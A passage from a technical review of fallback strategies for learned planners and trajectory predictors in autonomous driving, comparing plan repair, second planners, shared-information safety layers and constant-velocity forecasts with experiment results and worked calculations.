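SafetyNet's rule of choosing the nearest acceptable candidate suits a racing car better than the lorry example. Ögretmen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Racing*, trained a planner by trial and error in simulation to overtake a car that tries to block it. The blocking car steers towards whichever side the overtaking car takes, so a forecast of the blocking car's path becomes wrong as soon as the overtaking begins.

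In this simulation, an infeasible plan ends the attempt in failure, so a turn that is slightly too sharp would ruin an otherwise good overtaking manoeuvre. To prevent this, the safety layer replaces the infeasible plan with the most similar feasible trajectory. If the original plan was to pass on the left, the replacement usually does too. Ögretmen and colleagues describe the replacement as suboptimal but say it raises the success rate.

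Choosing a fallback for its similarity to the original plan works well when that plan is broadly sound and only slightly exceeds a limit, but poorly when the plan is fundamentally wrong, such as one that drives into a lorry.

Optimisation applies the same principle without a fixed list of candidates. A solver looks for the corrected plan u′ that minimises ‖u′ − u‖², where u is the learned plan, subject to limits on motion and distance from obstacles. If the learned plan passes a parked car at 0.3 m and the limit is 0.5 m, the solver can shift the path 0.2 m sideways and leave the speed unchanged. Some designs replace the distance limits with penalties, which, unlike limits, can be outweighed by other terms. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, FusionAssurance, whose solver weighs closeness to the learned trajectory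 against speed, comfort and a penalty for obstacles.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) directly compares several such fallbacks, each built around the same learned planner, SparseDriveV2. The tests used 160 simulated routes with unusual hazards or their ordinary counterparts. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions.

| Fallback | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
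| None | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Brake when a safe distance is violated | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| Optimise speed along the learned path | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Optimise speed and steering | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| AutoAgent0's search for a recovery manoeuvre | 83.8% | 80.7 |

All three conventional fallbacks reduced the number of successful routes. In one scene, the version that kept the learned path braked for a hazard, then stalled until time ran out. The version that could also steer completed more routes but had a lower driving score, perhaps because its sideways movements caused new collisions.

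These results probably understate what the conventional methods can do. The team that proposed the winning system also built the others and ran each route only once. A correction took effect only if it scored higher than the learned plan. In a scene with animals crossing the road, the safe-distance rule correctly produced a plan to brake, but the car collided because the learned plan scored higher and was chosen instead.

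### A second planner

*Mosaic* reuses no part of the rejected plan, but it has another available because two planners each propose a trajectory at every time step. FlowDrive* is a learned planner with handcrafted selection added, and PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates 15 simple options (five speeds at three sideways positions) and picks the best.

A shared check rejects a trajectory if it predicts that the ego vehicle would be at fault in a collision within 2 s, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction. If both trajectories pass, the ego vehicle follows the one with the higher score. If only one passes, it follows that one, and if neither does, it brakes at 8 m/s².

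The score rewards progress as well as safety. It is based on a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). The system multiplies this average by factors for collisions, road position and driving direction. Another factor penalises plans that barely move, so a plan that covers only 10% of the distance expected at the current speed loses half its score. A waiting car therefore moves off if either planner finds a safe way forward.

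On 1,118 scenes from nuPlan, PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. Both failed together in 0.12%, or 197 of 166,806 steps. That is about 70 times the rate expected if the failures were independent, which is about 0.0017% (0.0045 × 0.0037). Some overlap is to be expected, because a car that suddenly turns across the road is a problem for any planner, and the check compares both plans with the same simple forecast. When one planner failed, the other had an acceptable plan roughly 70% of the time.

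In an ablation, the team removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. The other cars in the test scenes react to the ego vehicle, and a scene scores zero if the ego vehicle commits a serious safety violation.

| Version | At-fault collisions | Scenes with zero score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive* with its original check | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
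| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

Adding the check to both planners reduced collisions from 40 to 16. Adding a second planner to a checked one made no real difference to collisions, but it raised the score, and fewer scenes scored zero. In this experiment, the car could often switch to an alternative plan instead of braking, and doing so did not make it less safe.

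The figure for the check includes the effect of the emergency brake, because only the check triggers the brake. The planners' original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s². The shared check changed both the speed limit and the braking strength, so the drop from 25 collisions to about 16 can't be attributed to either change alone. A calculation suggests that braking strength matters at higher speeds. A car travelling at speed v detects a stationary obstacle when it is 2v away and needs v²/(2a) to stop, so it stops in time if v is at most 4a. The highest safe speed is therefore 58 km/h with a = 4.05 m/s² and 115 km/h with a = 8 m/s², ignoring any delay in the brakes.

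The team inspected all 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin just before an unavoidable crash. If the same ten were among the 40, the check and the brake together prevented 24 of the other 30.

The second planner helped more in interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes. *Mosaic* scored 54.1 there, against 44.1 for FlowDrive* and 41.2 for PDM-Closed in its original form. Choosing the better of the two planners in hindsight for each of the eight scene types would give 49.6. Most of *Mosaic*'s gain beyond that came from ten scenes with crashed cars in the way. Each planner scored zero on these when used alone, but *Mosaic*, which can switch between them midway, scored 29.8. Ten scenes are too few to estimate how often this would work.

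### Sharing information between the two layers

A fallback may also be too cautious because the check lacks information that the learned system has. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from an earlier design with this weakness. A simple lidar program, separate from the learned system, looks for obstacles that the learned system has missed. Lidar measures distance with laser light, and the program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

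y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 m, it would detect anything at least 0.9 m tall from 30 m away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay could then drive at up to 57 km/h and still stop in time.

The earlier design responds to a missed obstacle with a full stop. But it has no lane information, so it also stops for objects beside the road that the car would have passed safely. The new design exchanges information in both directions:

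- The learned system tells the safety layer where the lanes are. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.
- The safety layer tells the planner which limits its plan has broken. The planner may then propose a new plan, and the car brakes only if that one fails as well.

Safety engineers normally forbid the first kind of exchange because a learned module might pass its errors to the safety layer meant to catch them. Bansal and colleagues prove that the exchange preserves the original guarantee under certain conditions. The safety layer may use lane detection because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. It may not use a module that feeds into obstacle detection, since a fault in that module could disable both the learned detector and its backup.

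The guarantee covers cases in which only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, sharing information makes a failure more likely. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure by itself, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of failure is f₁ without sharing and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with it. For f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, sharing raises the probability from 50% to 70%, compared with 90% for a car with no safety layer.

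How often both modules fail together is therefore crucial. In the main experiment, both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single network that combines camera and lidar data. This satisfies the formal definition because neither output is calculated from the other, but an unusual image could plausibly corrupt both.

The team tested lane sharing in simulation with a stationary obstacle close to the car's lane. The earlier design completed 1 of 10 runs and the new one completed 7, with no collisions in either case. Releasing the accelerator preserves more progress than stopping, but it still slows the car. Successful runs of the new design took about 15.1 s, while the network alone completed all ten runs in about 10.5 s each.

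When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs. With either safety layer, the car never crashed, but it also never completed a run, because the experiment ended whenever the car stopped. The second kind of exchange needs a planner that accepts new limits, which TransFuser++ doesn't, so Bansal and colleagues tested it on nuPlan. There, the car completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes before it needed the emergency brake. They report no nuPlan runs without the exchange, so it is unclear how much the exchange contributed to this result. The proof and the experiments cover only stationary obstacles.

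### Searching for a way out

*AutoAgent0* also uses the reason for a rejection, but passes it to a different planner. Its check scores each plan for collisions, road position, time to collision, progress and lane keeping. If the learned planner offers no acceptable plan, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, uses the camera images to choose from up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing, passing an obstacle in the next lane or making a three-point turn. Ordinary software then generates trajectories for that manoeuvre with different speeds and sideways distances, and the check tests each one. If all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. If no trajectory passes after at most three attempts, the car brakes.

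The check alone can't detect that a car is stuck. A stationary car in its lane with nothing approaching gets full marks for everything except progress, so it scores 7/12 ≈ 0.58, which is enough to pass. The system therefore has separate rules for detecting a lasting blockage.

The team added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2. Until the last step, the fallback was to brake.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
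|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of objects for the check | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres instead of immediate braking | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The check and braking removed 79% of collisions but also reduced the number of successful routes. Better object detection then improved both figures because the check missed fewer road users and raised fewer false alarms. Better detection added more successful routes than the recovery manoeuvres did.

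Per 100 routes, recovery added about nine successes and about nine or ten collisions. The collision total was still only a third of the learned planner's, but a manufacturer might reasonably prefer a car that gets stuck more often and collides less.

A further ablation kept the check fixed and varied how the system chose its manoeuvre. Choosing at random was worse than braking, with 73.0% of routes successful and 0.210 collisions per route. Success rose to 77.0% when the language model chose, and to 77.3% when it had up to three attempts with the same input. It reached 83.4% when the model had the same number of attempts but was also given the reasons for earlier rejections and barred from repeating the failed type of manoeuvre. Collisions rose slightly between these last two versions, from 0.125 to 0.145 per route. Extra manoeuvres are thus of little use unless the system can tell which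 one fits the scene, and much of the gain came from using the reason for the rejection.

The system isn't ready for a moving car. Its main experiments used Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which took a median of 4.2 s to answer a recovery request. A car at 10 m/s travels 42 m in that time. The simulator paused until the answer arrived, and the paper acknowledges that its safety results don't show protection during a real delay. A car already stopped behind a lorry can wait four seconds, but a car approaching one needs an ordinary fallback in the meantime. The manoeuvres also made the ride less comfortable in a second benchmark, where success with SparseDriveV2 rose from 48.8% to 63.6% but the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

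### When the fallback itself causes a crash

The system by Janssen and colleagues uses the same risk map to check a path and to plan the fallback. TransFuser++ proposes a path, and the system then applies traffic rules using a knowledge graph, which stores the objects in the scene and the relations between them. For example, if an ambulance is approaching a junction, the ego vehicle loses its right of way and the junction becomes a high-risk area on the map. When the proposed path crosses an area above the risk threshold, a second planner searches the map for the lowest-risk path towards the same destination, without using the rejected path.

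The team simulated 160 variations of a vehicle running a red light. The table shows how many runs had each kind of crash. TFv6 is a newer learned planner without a fallback.

| Crash | TransFuser++ | With check and fallback | TFv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| With a roadside object | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The team's main result is an 89% reduction in collisions between vehicles. The reduction is 75% if the new crashes into trees and fences are included, assuming no run had both kinds of crash, and the newer planner has fewer crashes in total. The roadside crashes happened when the fallback swerved away from the other vehicle along a path that needed more steering than the car could manage at that moment. A feasibility check on the fallback path, like SafetyNet's, might have caught this, but the system checks only the learned path.

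The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of the fallback, and it doesn't measure progress. A version that only braked might have avoided the fences, or it might have stopped in the path of the other vehicle. The system also received some perfect information from the simulator, including the speeds of other road users and which vehicles were ambulances. It ran slower than real time.

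### Four fallbacks under the same check

The clearest comparison of fallbacks comes from a simulated robot arm, not a vehicle. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, studied an arm that carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object can cause a short circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once. The check looks three control steps ahead and rejects commands that would bring the object too close. The team kept the learned controller, the check and its safety margin fixed and compared four responses to a rejected command:

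- holding still
- retreating in the direction that increases the distance fastest
- trying a list of alternatives, starting with those most like the original command
- calculating a small correction that satisfies the limit.

Holding still reduced the share of completed tasks by 0.28 to 0.30 compared with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. The two methods that stayed close to the original command removed less of the hazard than retreating did. The shape of the forbidden zone mattered much less than the choice of fallback, once the team had adjusted the margin for each shape.

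Holding still probably did poorly because nothing in the scene changes, so the controller keeps issuing the command that the check has just rejected. Retreating gives it a new starting point. A car behind a lorry could get stuck in the same way, but the arm's numbers don't apply to cars. An arm can stop almost at once and back away through space it has just left, while a moving car has to brake first and may have another car behind it. In one simulated run in *AutoAgent0*, a car failed several times to pass a blocking vehicle, then reversed, gained enough room to pass on the right, and completed the route without a collision.

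## How accurate is a handcrafted forecast when it replaces a learned one?

A replacement forecast is useful only if it comes close to what another driver does. The two Karlsruhe papers (Abouelazm et al. and Baden et al.) claim that rule-based fallbacks like SafetyNet's are less accurate than learned predictors, but neither gives much support for this.

Abouelazm and colleagues cite *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments*, a systematic review by Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2023) of 64 articles on predicting how pedestrians move near vehicles in unstructured environments. SafetyNet's candidate paths follow a traffic lane, so evidence that learned predictors beat rules for pedestrians would not show how well those paths predict a car's motion.

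Baden and colleagues cite only the SafetyNet paper, which replaces plans, not forecasts, and doesn't measure how accurate the replacements are.

Learned predictors lead the accuracy benchmarks, so they are plausibly more accurate than handcrafted ones on average. But a fallback replaces only the forecasts that the check rejects, and the network may be least accurate in those cases.

### Only the rejected cases count

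Suppose the check rejects a share r of all forecasts. Let a be the network's mean error on the accepted forecasts, e its mean error on the rejected ones, and f the fallback's mean error on those same rejected cases. The overall mean error is

- (1 − r)·a + r·e without replacement
- (1 − r)·a + r·f with replacement.

Replacement therefore changes the mean error by r·(f − e). The network's accuracy on accepted forecasts cancels out, however good it is.

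The table uses invented numbers, with r = 10%, a = 0.5 m and f = 2.0 m.

| Rejected forecasts | Learned error on them | Mean error without replacement | Mean error with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are bad | 3.0 m | 0.75 m | 0.65 m |
| Half are bad, half are false alarms | 1.75 m | 0.625 m | 0.65 m |

In the second row, the false alarms have the same 0.5 m error as accepted forecasts, which brings the average down to (3.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.75 m. The same fallback therefore lowers the mean error in the first row but raises it in the second. With these numbers, replacement helps as long as fewer than 40% of the rejections are false alarms. That threshold would probably be higher for a real fallback, which would likely do better on false alarms than on true failures because false alarms tend to occur in easier scenes.

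A handcrafted replacement is more likely to improve accuracy when the learned forecast fails a test of road position than when it fails a test of acceleration. A forecast can break the acceleration limit just because a single point is slightly out of place, and almost any handcrafted path would then be less accurate. A forecast that leaves the road and crosses a building may be 10 m wrong, so even a crude replacement could be closer.

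### A planning-based fallback under distribution shift

In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) directly tested replacing learned forecasts with handcrafted ones, using recorded traffic from the INTERACTION dataset. Each predictor received 10 time steps of past movement and forecast the next 30.

Their learned predictor was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Additional layers let it account for nearby vehicles. The fallback instead assumed that drivers choose trajectories with a low cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for:

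- deviation from the speed limit
- deviation from the following distance that the Intelligent Driver Model recommends
- acceleration and jerk
- closeness to other road users
- distance from a short-term goal, such as a stop sign.

The researchers chose these terms by hand but fitted the weights to recorded driving, so the fallback is only partly handcrafted. It first predicts the motion of the farthest surrounding vehicle, assuming that vehicle keeps its current speed, and then works inwards to the vehicle of interest.

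Sun and colleagues created three kinds of distribution shift:

- **New exits.** They trained both predictors on 1,948 examples of vehicles that left a roundabout by one particular lane, then tested them on all routes.
- **New maps.** They trained on 39,764 examples covering every exit of that roundabout, then tested on other maps.
- **Noisy input.** They trained on all maps, then added random errors to the observed positions in the test. The errors had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so they displaced the whole history as well as making it jitter.

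They also compared four ways to decide when to switch to the fallback:

- **Ensemble.** Five versions of the network, trained from different starting points, each make a forecast. The system switches if their end positions differ too much.
- **GAN.** A network learns to tell recorded motion histories from artificial ones. The system switches if the current history doesn't look like a recorded one.
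- **Classifier.** A second network sees the scene, the history and the forecast. It learns to recognise forecasts whose error is more than two standard deviations above the training average.
- **Online test.** The system watches what the vehicle does for the next 5 or 30 steps and switches if the forecast made that movement too unlikely.

The table gives the ADE in metres. "Usual" means data like the training data, and "shifted" means data with the shift.

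| Predictor | New exits: usual | Shifted | New maps: usual | Shifted | Noisy input: usual | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.527 | 2.965 | 0.367 | 1.691 | 0.356 | 7.086 |
| Fallback alone | 0.721 | 0.80 | 0.822 | 1.063 | 0.819 | 1.043 |
| Switch by ensemble | 0.546 | 1.270 | 0.389 | 0.937 | 0.390 | 2.269 |
| Switch by GAN | 0.519 | 0.912 | – | – | 0.356 | 1.465 |
| Switch by classifier | 0.538 | 0.680 | 0.372 | 0.742 | 0.349 | 1.059 |
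| Switch after 5 steps | 0.489 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.846 | 0.319 | 1.521 |
| Switch after 30 steps | 0.418 | 0.616 | 0.328 | 0.644 | 0.295 | 0.902 |

In this experiment, the rule-based fallback was less accurate than the network on all the usual data but more accurate on all the shifted data. The network's error grew five- to twentyfold under the shifts, while the fallback's grew by 11 to 29%.

If shifted cases are common enough, using the fallback for every forecast, without a detector, is more accurate overall than always using the learned predictor. For new exits, the fallback's error is 0.19 m higher than the learned predictor's on usual cases and 2.16 m lower on shifted ones, so the fallback is more accurate overall when more than 0.19 / (0.19 + 2.16) ≈ 8% of cases are shifted. The threshold is 42% for new maps and 7% for noisy input.

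The classifier did better than either predictor alone in the first two experiments. With new exits, its error was 0.680 m, compared with 0.80 m for the fallback, because it kept many of the network's forecasts that were still good. On the usual data, it changed the error by about 1 cm at most, so false alarms had little effect on accuracy. But with noisy input, it was slightly worse than the fallback alone (1.059 m against 1.043 m), even though it classified over 99% of the shifted cases correctly. Presumably, few good learned forecasts were left to keep.

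Sun and colleagues attribute the classifier's success to faults in the forecasts themselves, such as leaving the road or failing to stop at a stop sign. SafetyNet's layer tests plans for the same faults, which suggests that a feasibility check with fixed rules could have found some of the same bad forecasts. Sun and colleagues also point out that such a classifier can miss forecasts that are wrong but plausible. The ensemble was less reliable because its members often agreed on a wrong forecast.

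The 30-step version of the online test estimates what a near-perfect switch could achieve, but it can't be used in practice because it requires the whole outcome to be known. On the usual data, it reduced the network's error by 11 to 21%, so the fallback was sometimes better in familiar traffic too. Many of the network's failures there came from forecasting that vehicles would move on when they were standing or crawling at a stop sign or in congestion. The classifier achieved almost none of the possible reduction in error.

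A switch can also be right less often than another and still give a lower error, because a wrong choice matters little when the two forecasts are nearly equally good. On the usual data in the second experiment, the 5-step test was right in only 52% of cases, compared with 93% for the classifier, but its error was lower (0.348 m against 0.372 m). The 5-step test had an advantage, though, because it used the start of the actual outcome.

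The experiment probably made the fallback look better than it would in a car, partly because Sun and colleagues gave both predictors the vehicle's true route, including its exit from the roundabout. The fallback always stayed on that route, while the network sometimes predicted a different one. A real system wouldn't have the silver car's route, and a fallback that followed a route to the wrong exit could be off by much more than 0.8 m. In some recordings, though, the supplied route was wrong, and the fallback followed it anyway.

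Second, the network was simple and is now old. Sun and colleagues call both of their predictors very basic, and they trained the network on fewer than 2,000 examples, which is very few. They reasonably argue that better networks will still face unfamiliar situations, but the size of the errors in those situations could be quite different.

### Newer networks on unfamiliar data

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, repeated the idea with a stronger network and a much simpler fallback. They used MTR, a leading forecaster at the time, and fell back on constant velocity, which assumes that a vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. They trained another network alongside MTR to choose between the two. They then tested the system on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on, without retraining.

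| minADE in metres | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity alone | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Learned switch between them | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| Switch when three MTR networks disagree | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset, for comparison | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Constant velocity had less than half of MTR's error on Argoverse, even though MTR was scored on the best of its six forecasts and constant velocity made only one. The paper's text gives the opposite direction of transfer for this result, but the table is clear.

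The right-hand column shows that a fallback can reduce error even when it is less accurate on average. Constant velocity was worse than MTR overall, but the learned switch reduced the error from 5.03 to 4.41 m by using it in the right cases. When the system switched on disagreement instead, the error rose to 6.15 m. Both versions used the same kind of network and fallback, so the choice of cases determined whether replacement helped or harmed. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, treats deciding when to switch as a central challenge for such systems.

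However, results differ on how badly a modern network fails on unfamiliar data. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested MTR on other pairs of datasets. Its minADE6 was 1.36 m when trained on nuPlan and tested on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and 0.79 m when trained on Waymo's data and tested on nuPlan. A straight-line fallback is unlikely to improve on forecasts that good.

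Neither team isolates the cause of the difference. The datasets vary in difficulty, but MTR's error of 6.85 m is about 17 times its error when trained on Argoverse itself, which seems too large to come from new streets alone. Differences in how the two datasets record traffic may have contributed.

Zong and colleagues also ran Li and colleagues' switching system on their dataset pairs. Its errors were 3.66 m and 3.12 m, far larger than those of MTR alone. They suggest that the switch chose badly because the roads were unfamiliar.

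Their table lists two versions of the endpoint error, one of which adds a penalty of (1 − p)² when the best forecast had a probability p below 1. For the switching system, the two versions are identical in both tests (9.214 m in one and 8.373 m in the other), which should happen only if the system always output a single path with a probability of 1. Either it selected constant velocity every time, or the rerun kept only one of MTR's forecasts when it selected MTR. In both cases, one path from the switching system is being compared with the best of six from MTR alone. Zong and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Their rerun is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost by switching, but their results for MTR alone are a good reason not to assume that every network fails on new data.

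*Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies how to blend several predictors, and tests a more sophisticated rule-based predictor as part of that work. This predictor generates a tree of possible manoeuvres and rates each branch by a ranked list of rules, beginning with avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The paper compares it with three networks, each trained on a different city. On a Lyft dataset, the networks did poorly and the rule-based predictor remained accurate.

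In Pittsburgh, the rule-based predictor's average error was much worse than the networks'. Tong and colleagues explain that it first estimates which lane a driver wants and then forecasts that the driver will stay there. This usually works, but choosing the wrong lane leads to a very large error. If such a predictor is 1 m off in 95% of cases and 20 m off in the other 5%, its mean error is 1.95 m. A network that is always 1.5 m off has a lower mean error, although the rule-based forecast is closer in 95% of cases.

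### Constant velocity on familiar data

Most forecasts concern ordinary traffic, which resembles the data a network was trained on. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) provide recent baselines for such traffic in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*. They tested simple predictors on 24,984 scenes from Argoverse 2, with a 6-second horizon. Their network was a small LSTM that received only the past movement of one road user, with no map or information about neighbouring road users.

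| Predictor | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 3.11 m | 8.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.40 m | 11.62 m |
| Constant acceleration | 10.24 m | 30.44 m |

Gadzhiev and Morochko found that the network's error was 24 to 30% lower than constant velocity's on both straight stretches and turns, at every observation rate. Even a minimal learned predictor is therefore more accurate than constant velocity in ordinary driving. They had expected the network's lead to disappear on straight roads when they reduced the number of observations per second.

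For pedestrians, however, constant velocity was more accurate than the LSTM. Gadzhiev and Morochko also cite work from 2020 in which it outperformed several neural networks for pedestrians. A simple rule can therefore be hard to beat for pedestrians, the group covered by the review that Abouelazm and colleagues cite. The LSTM's result may partly reflect a shortage of pedestrians in its training data, though, since only about 6% of the test scenes concern pedestrians and the training scenes come from the same dataset.

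Constant acceleration did far worse than constant velocity, although it uses more information about the vehicle's motion. It estimates acceleration from the last three positions, and small position errors strongly affect that estimate, as they do in a feasibility check. An acceleration error of 1 m/s² displaces the end of a 6-second forecast by ½ · 1 · 6² = 18 m. When Gadzhiev and Morochko used positions one second apart instead of a tenth of a second, constant acceleration's error fell from 10.24 to 5.98 m. The same noise that caused the check to reject the learned forecast can therefore make the fallback inaccurate too.

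These baselines give a rough estimate of the error if a system applied the Karlsruhe group's limits to HPTR and replaced every rejected forecast with a constant-velocity one. HPTR's most probable forecast has an ADE of 2.24 m, compared with 4.40 m for constant velocity, and the check rejects 89.1% of HPTR's forecasts. If the rejected cases are typical, replacing them raises the mean error by 0.891 · (4.40 − 2.24) ≈ 1.9 m, to about 4.2 m.

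The rejected cases might not be typical, but that can hardly reverse the result. Even if HPTR made no error at all on its accepted forecasts, its mean error on the rejected ones would be at most 2.24 / 0.891 ≈ 2.5 m. For constant velocity to match that, it would need an average error of almost 20 m on the few accepted cases to have 4.40 m overall. (The estimate combines two different sets of scenes and assumes that the check rejects the most probable forecasts as often as the others.)

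The Karlsruhe group's claim is therefore almost certainly right for this combination of network, limits and fallback, mainly because the check rejects so many usable forecasts. A fallback that follows the lane would probably be more accurate than constant velocity in bends, but its average error on the rejected cases would still have to be under about 2.5 m to improve accuracy.

### What counts as a hard case

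A check with fewer false alarms would reject a smaller and harder set of cases. Many tests on hard cases are the wrong ones for measuring a handcrafted forecast's accuracy on that set, because they select cases that a simple handcrafted forecast predicts badly. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021) ranks cases by the error of a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that here extends the current motion in a straight line. *LongComp* (2025) still builds its difficult test sets from the average Kalman error after 2, 4 and 6 seconds.

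A set chosen this way consists of cases in which a straight-line forecast fails, so constant velocity will do badly on it whether or not the network does. The cases that are hardest for a Kalman filter are also not necessarily the hardest for the network. *FEND* (2023) found that the 1% of cases with the highest Kalman error had a lower average network error than the next few per cent. For a similar reason, *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) selects hard cases by the network's own error.

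*SAIL* (2026) reports errors for a current predictor on its own worst 1% of cases, where the best of its five forecasts has an average error of 6.84 m and an endpoint error of 17.21 m. These figures aren't comparable with constant velocity's 4.40 m on Argoverse 2, which is an average over all cases in a different test. A fair comparison would need constant velocity's error on the same worst 1%, which could be higher than the network's.

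On U-turns, where a learned predictor has failed badly, a constant-velocity fallback may well do worse. Abouelazm and colleagues report that on left U-turns, which were absent from the training data, HPTR's most probable forecast has an average error of 10.72 m and ends 30.3 m from the true position. A car that makes a left U-turn at 5 m/s with a radius of 6 m travels 30 m in 6 seconds, about 19 m of it on the half-circle, and ends 11 m behind its starting point and 12 m to the left. A constant-velocity forecast puts the car 30 m ahead of its starting point, which is 43 m from its true position.

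A lane-following fallback could do better here if it predicts that the driver wants to turn round. The f in the formula is the handcrafted forecast's error in the cases where a feasibility check rejects the learned forecast, and none of the studies above reports this error for any handcrafted forecast.

Even a good result would barely change a benchmark average. If a system could identify the worst 1% of *SAIL*'s cases in advance and replace those forecasts with perfect ones, the mean error would fall by only 0.01 · 6.84 ≈ 0.07 m. But a 17 m error at the end of a forecast can be the difference between the silver car waiting at the side street and being in the ego vehicle's lane.

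## Can the replacement forecast be better informed?

A constant-velocity forecast discards everything the network calculated about the scene, some of which may be right. For example, if the network predicts that the silver car will turn more sharply than a car can, it may still be correct that the car will turn. Other replacements keep part of the rejected forecast or add information from elsewhere.

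| Replacement | What it keeps | What it needs when a forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest feasible trajectory | The positions, as far as the limits allow | Only the limits |
| Patch for the bad steps | The steps before the fault, and often the later ones | The last sound velocity |
| The network's next candidate | The network's view of the scene | The other candidates and their probabilities |
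| A second predictor | Nothing, or some of the network's samples | A second forecast, and a way to weigh the two |
| A region around a forecast | The forecast at its centre | Recorded errors from similar cases |

The studies below report their methods' error across all forecasts, and none reports it for rejected forecasts alone. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about f, the replacement's error in the cases where the system would use it.

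### Repairing the forecast

A repair replaces the rejected forecast with the nearest trajectory that satisfies the limits. Ögretmen and colleagues' racing planner repairs plans this way. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) mentions a related method that corrects a network's forecasts to fit rules written in formal logic.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and the network forecasts that it will stop within 0.5 s. That requires braking at 20 m/s² and puts the car 2.5 m ahead. At a limit of 8 m/s², the stop takes 10 / 8 = 1.25 s and 10² / (2·8) = 6.25 m, so the repaired forecast has the car stop 3.75 m further on. (The repair also needs a rule against reversing. Otherwise the nearest feasible trajectory would overshoot and roll back to the 2.5 m mark.)

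Whether this helps depends on what the driver does. The table shows the error after 6 s.

| What the car does | Rejected forecast | Repaired forecast | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s² and stops | 7.5 m | 3.75 m | 50 m |
| Slows to 5 m/s within 1 s, then keeps that speed | 30 m | 26.25 m | 27.5 m |
| Keeps driving at 10 m/s | 57.5 m | 53.75 m | 0 m |

The repair halves the error if the car stops, but the repaired forecast, though drivable, is still almost 54 m wrong if the driver never meant to stop.

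The repair reduces the error in every row, and for acceleration limits there is a mathematical reason. The trajectories that satisfy such a limit form a convex set, so the average of any two of them also satisfies it. Moving a point to the nearest place in a convex set never takes it further from anything inside the set. So if the true trajectory satisfies the limit, the repair can't increase the forecast's root-mean-square distance from the true trajectory. But it can't reduce that distance by more than it moves the forecast, so moving a jagged path by 2 cm reduces the distance by at most 2 cm.

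This makes repair a good choice for forecasts that are only slightly jagged. If many of HPTR's rejected forecasts are like this, repairing them would avoid most of the roughly 1.9 m of extra error estimated for constant velocity.

Repairing a forecast that leaves the road is riskier, because the trajectories that stay on a road don't generally form a convex set. Suppose the road forks and the forecast runs across the grass between the two arms, ending 9 m from the left arm and 11 m from the right one. Moving the endpoint to the nearest road position puts it on the left arm. If the driver takes the right arm, the repair increases the error from 11 m to as much as 20 m.

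### Patching only the bad steps

Most of a rejected forecast may be sound. In Abouelazm and colleagues' test, HPTR's infeasible forecasts broke a limit at about 10 of their 60 time steps on average. A system could therefore replace those steps and keep the others.

Kamenev, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PredictionNet*, describe a patch of this type. Their network, developed at Nvidia, doesn't output a list of positions for each vehicle. It outputs a series of top-down maps covering the next 3 seconds, one for every sixth of a second. Each map shows where vehicles are likely to be and how fast they would be moving there. Software then traces each vehicle's path:

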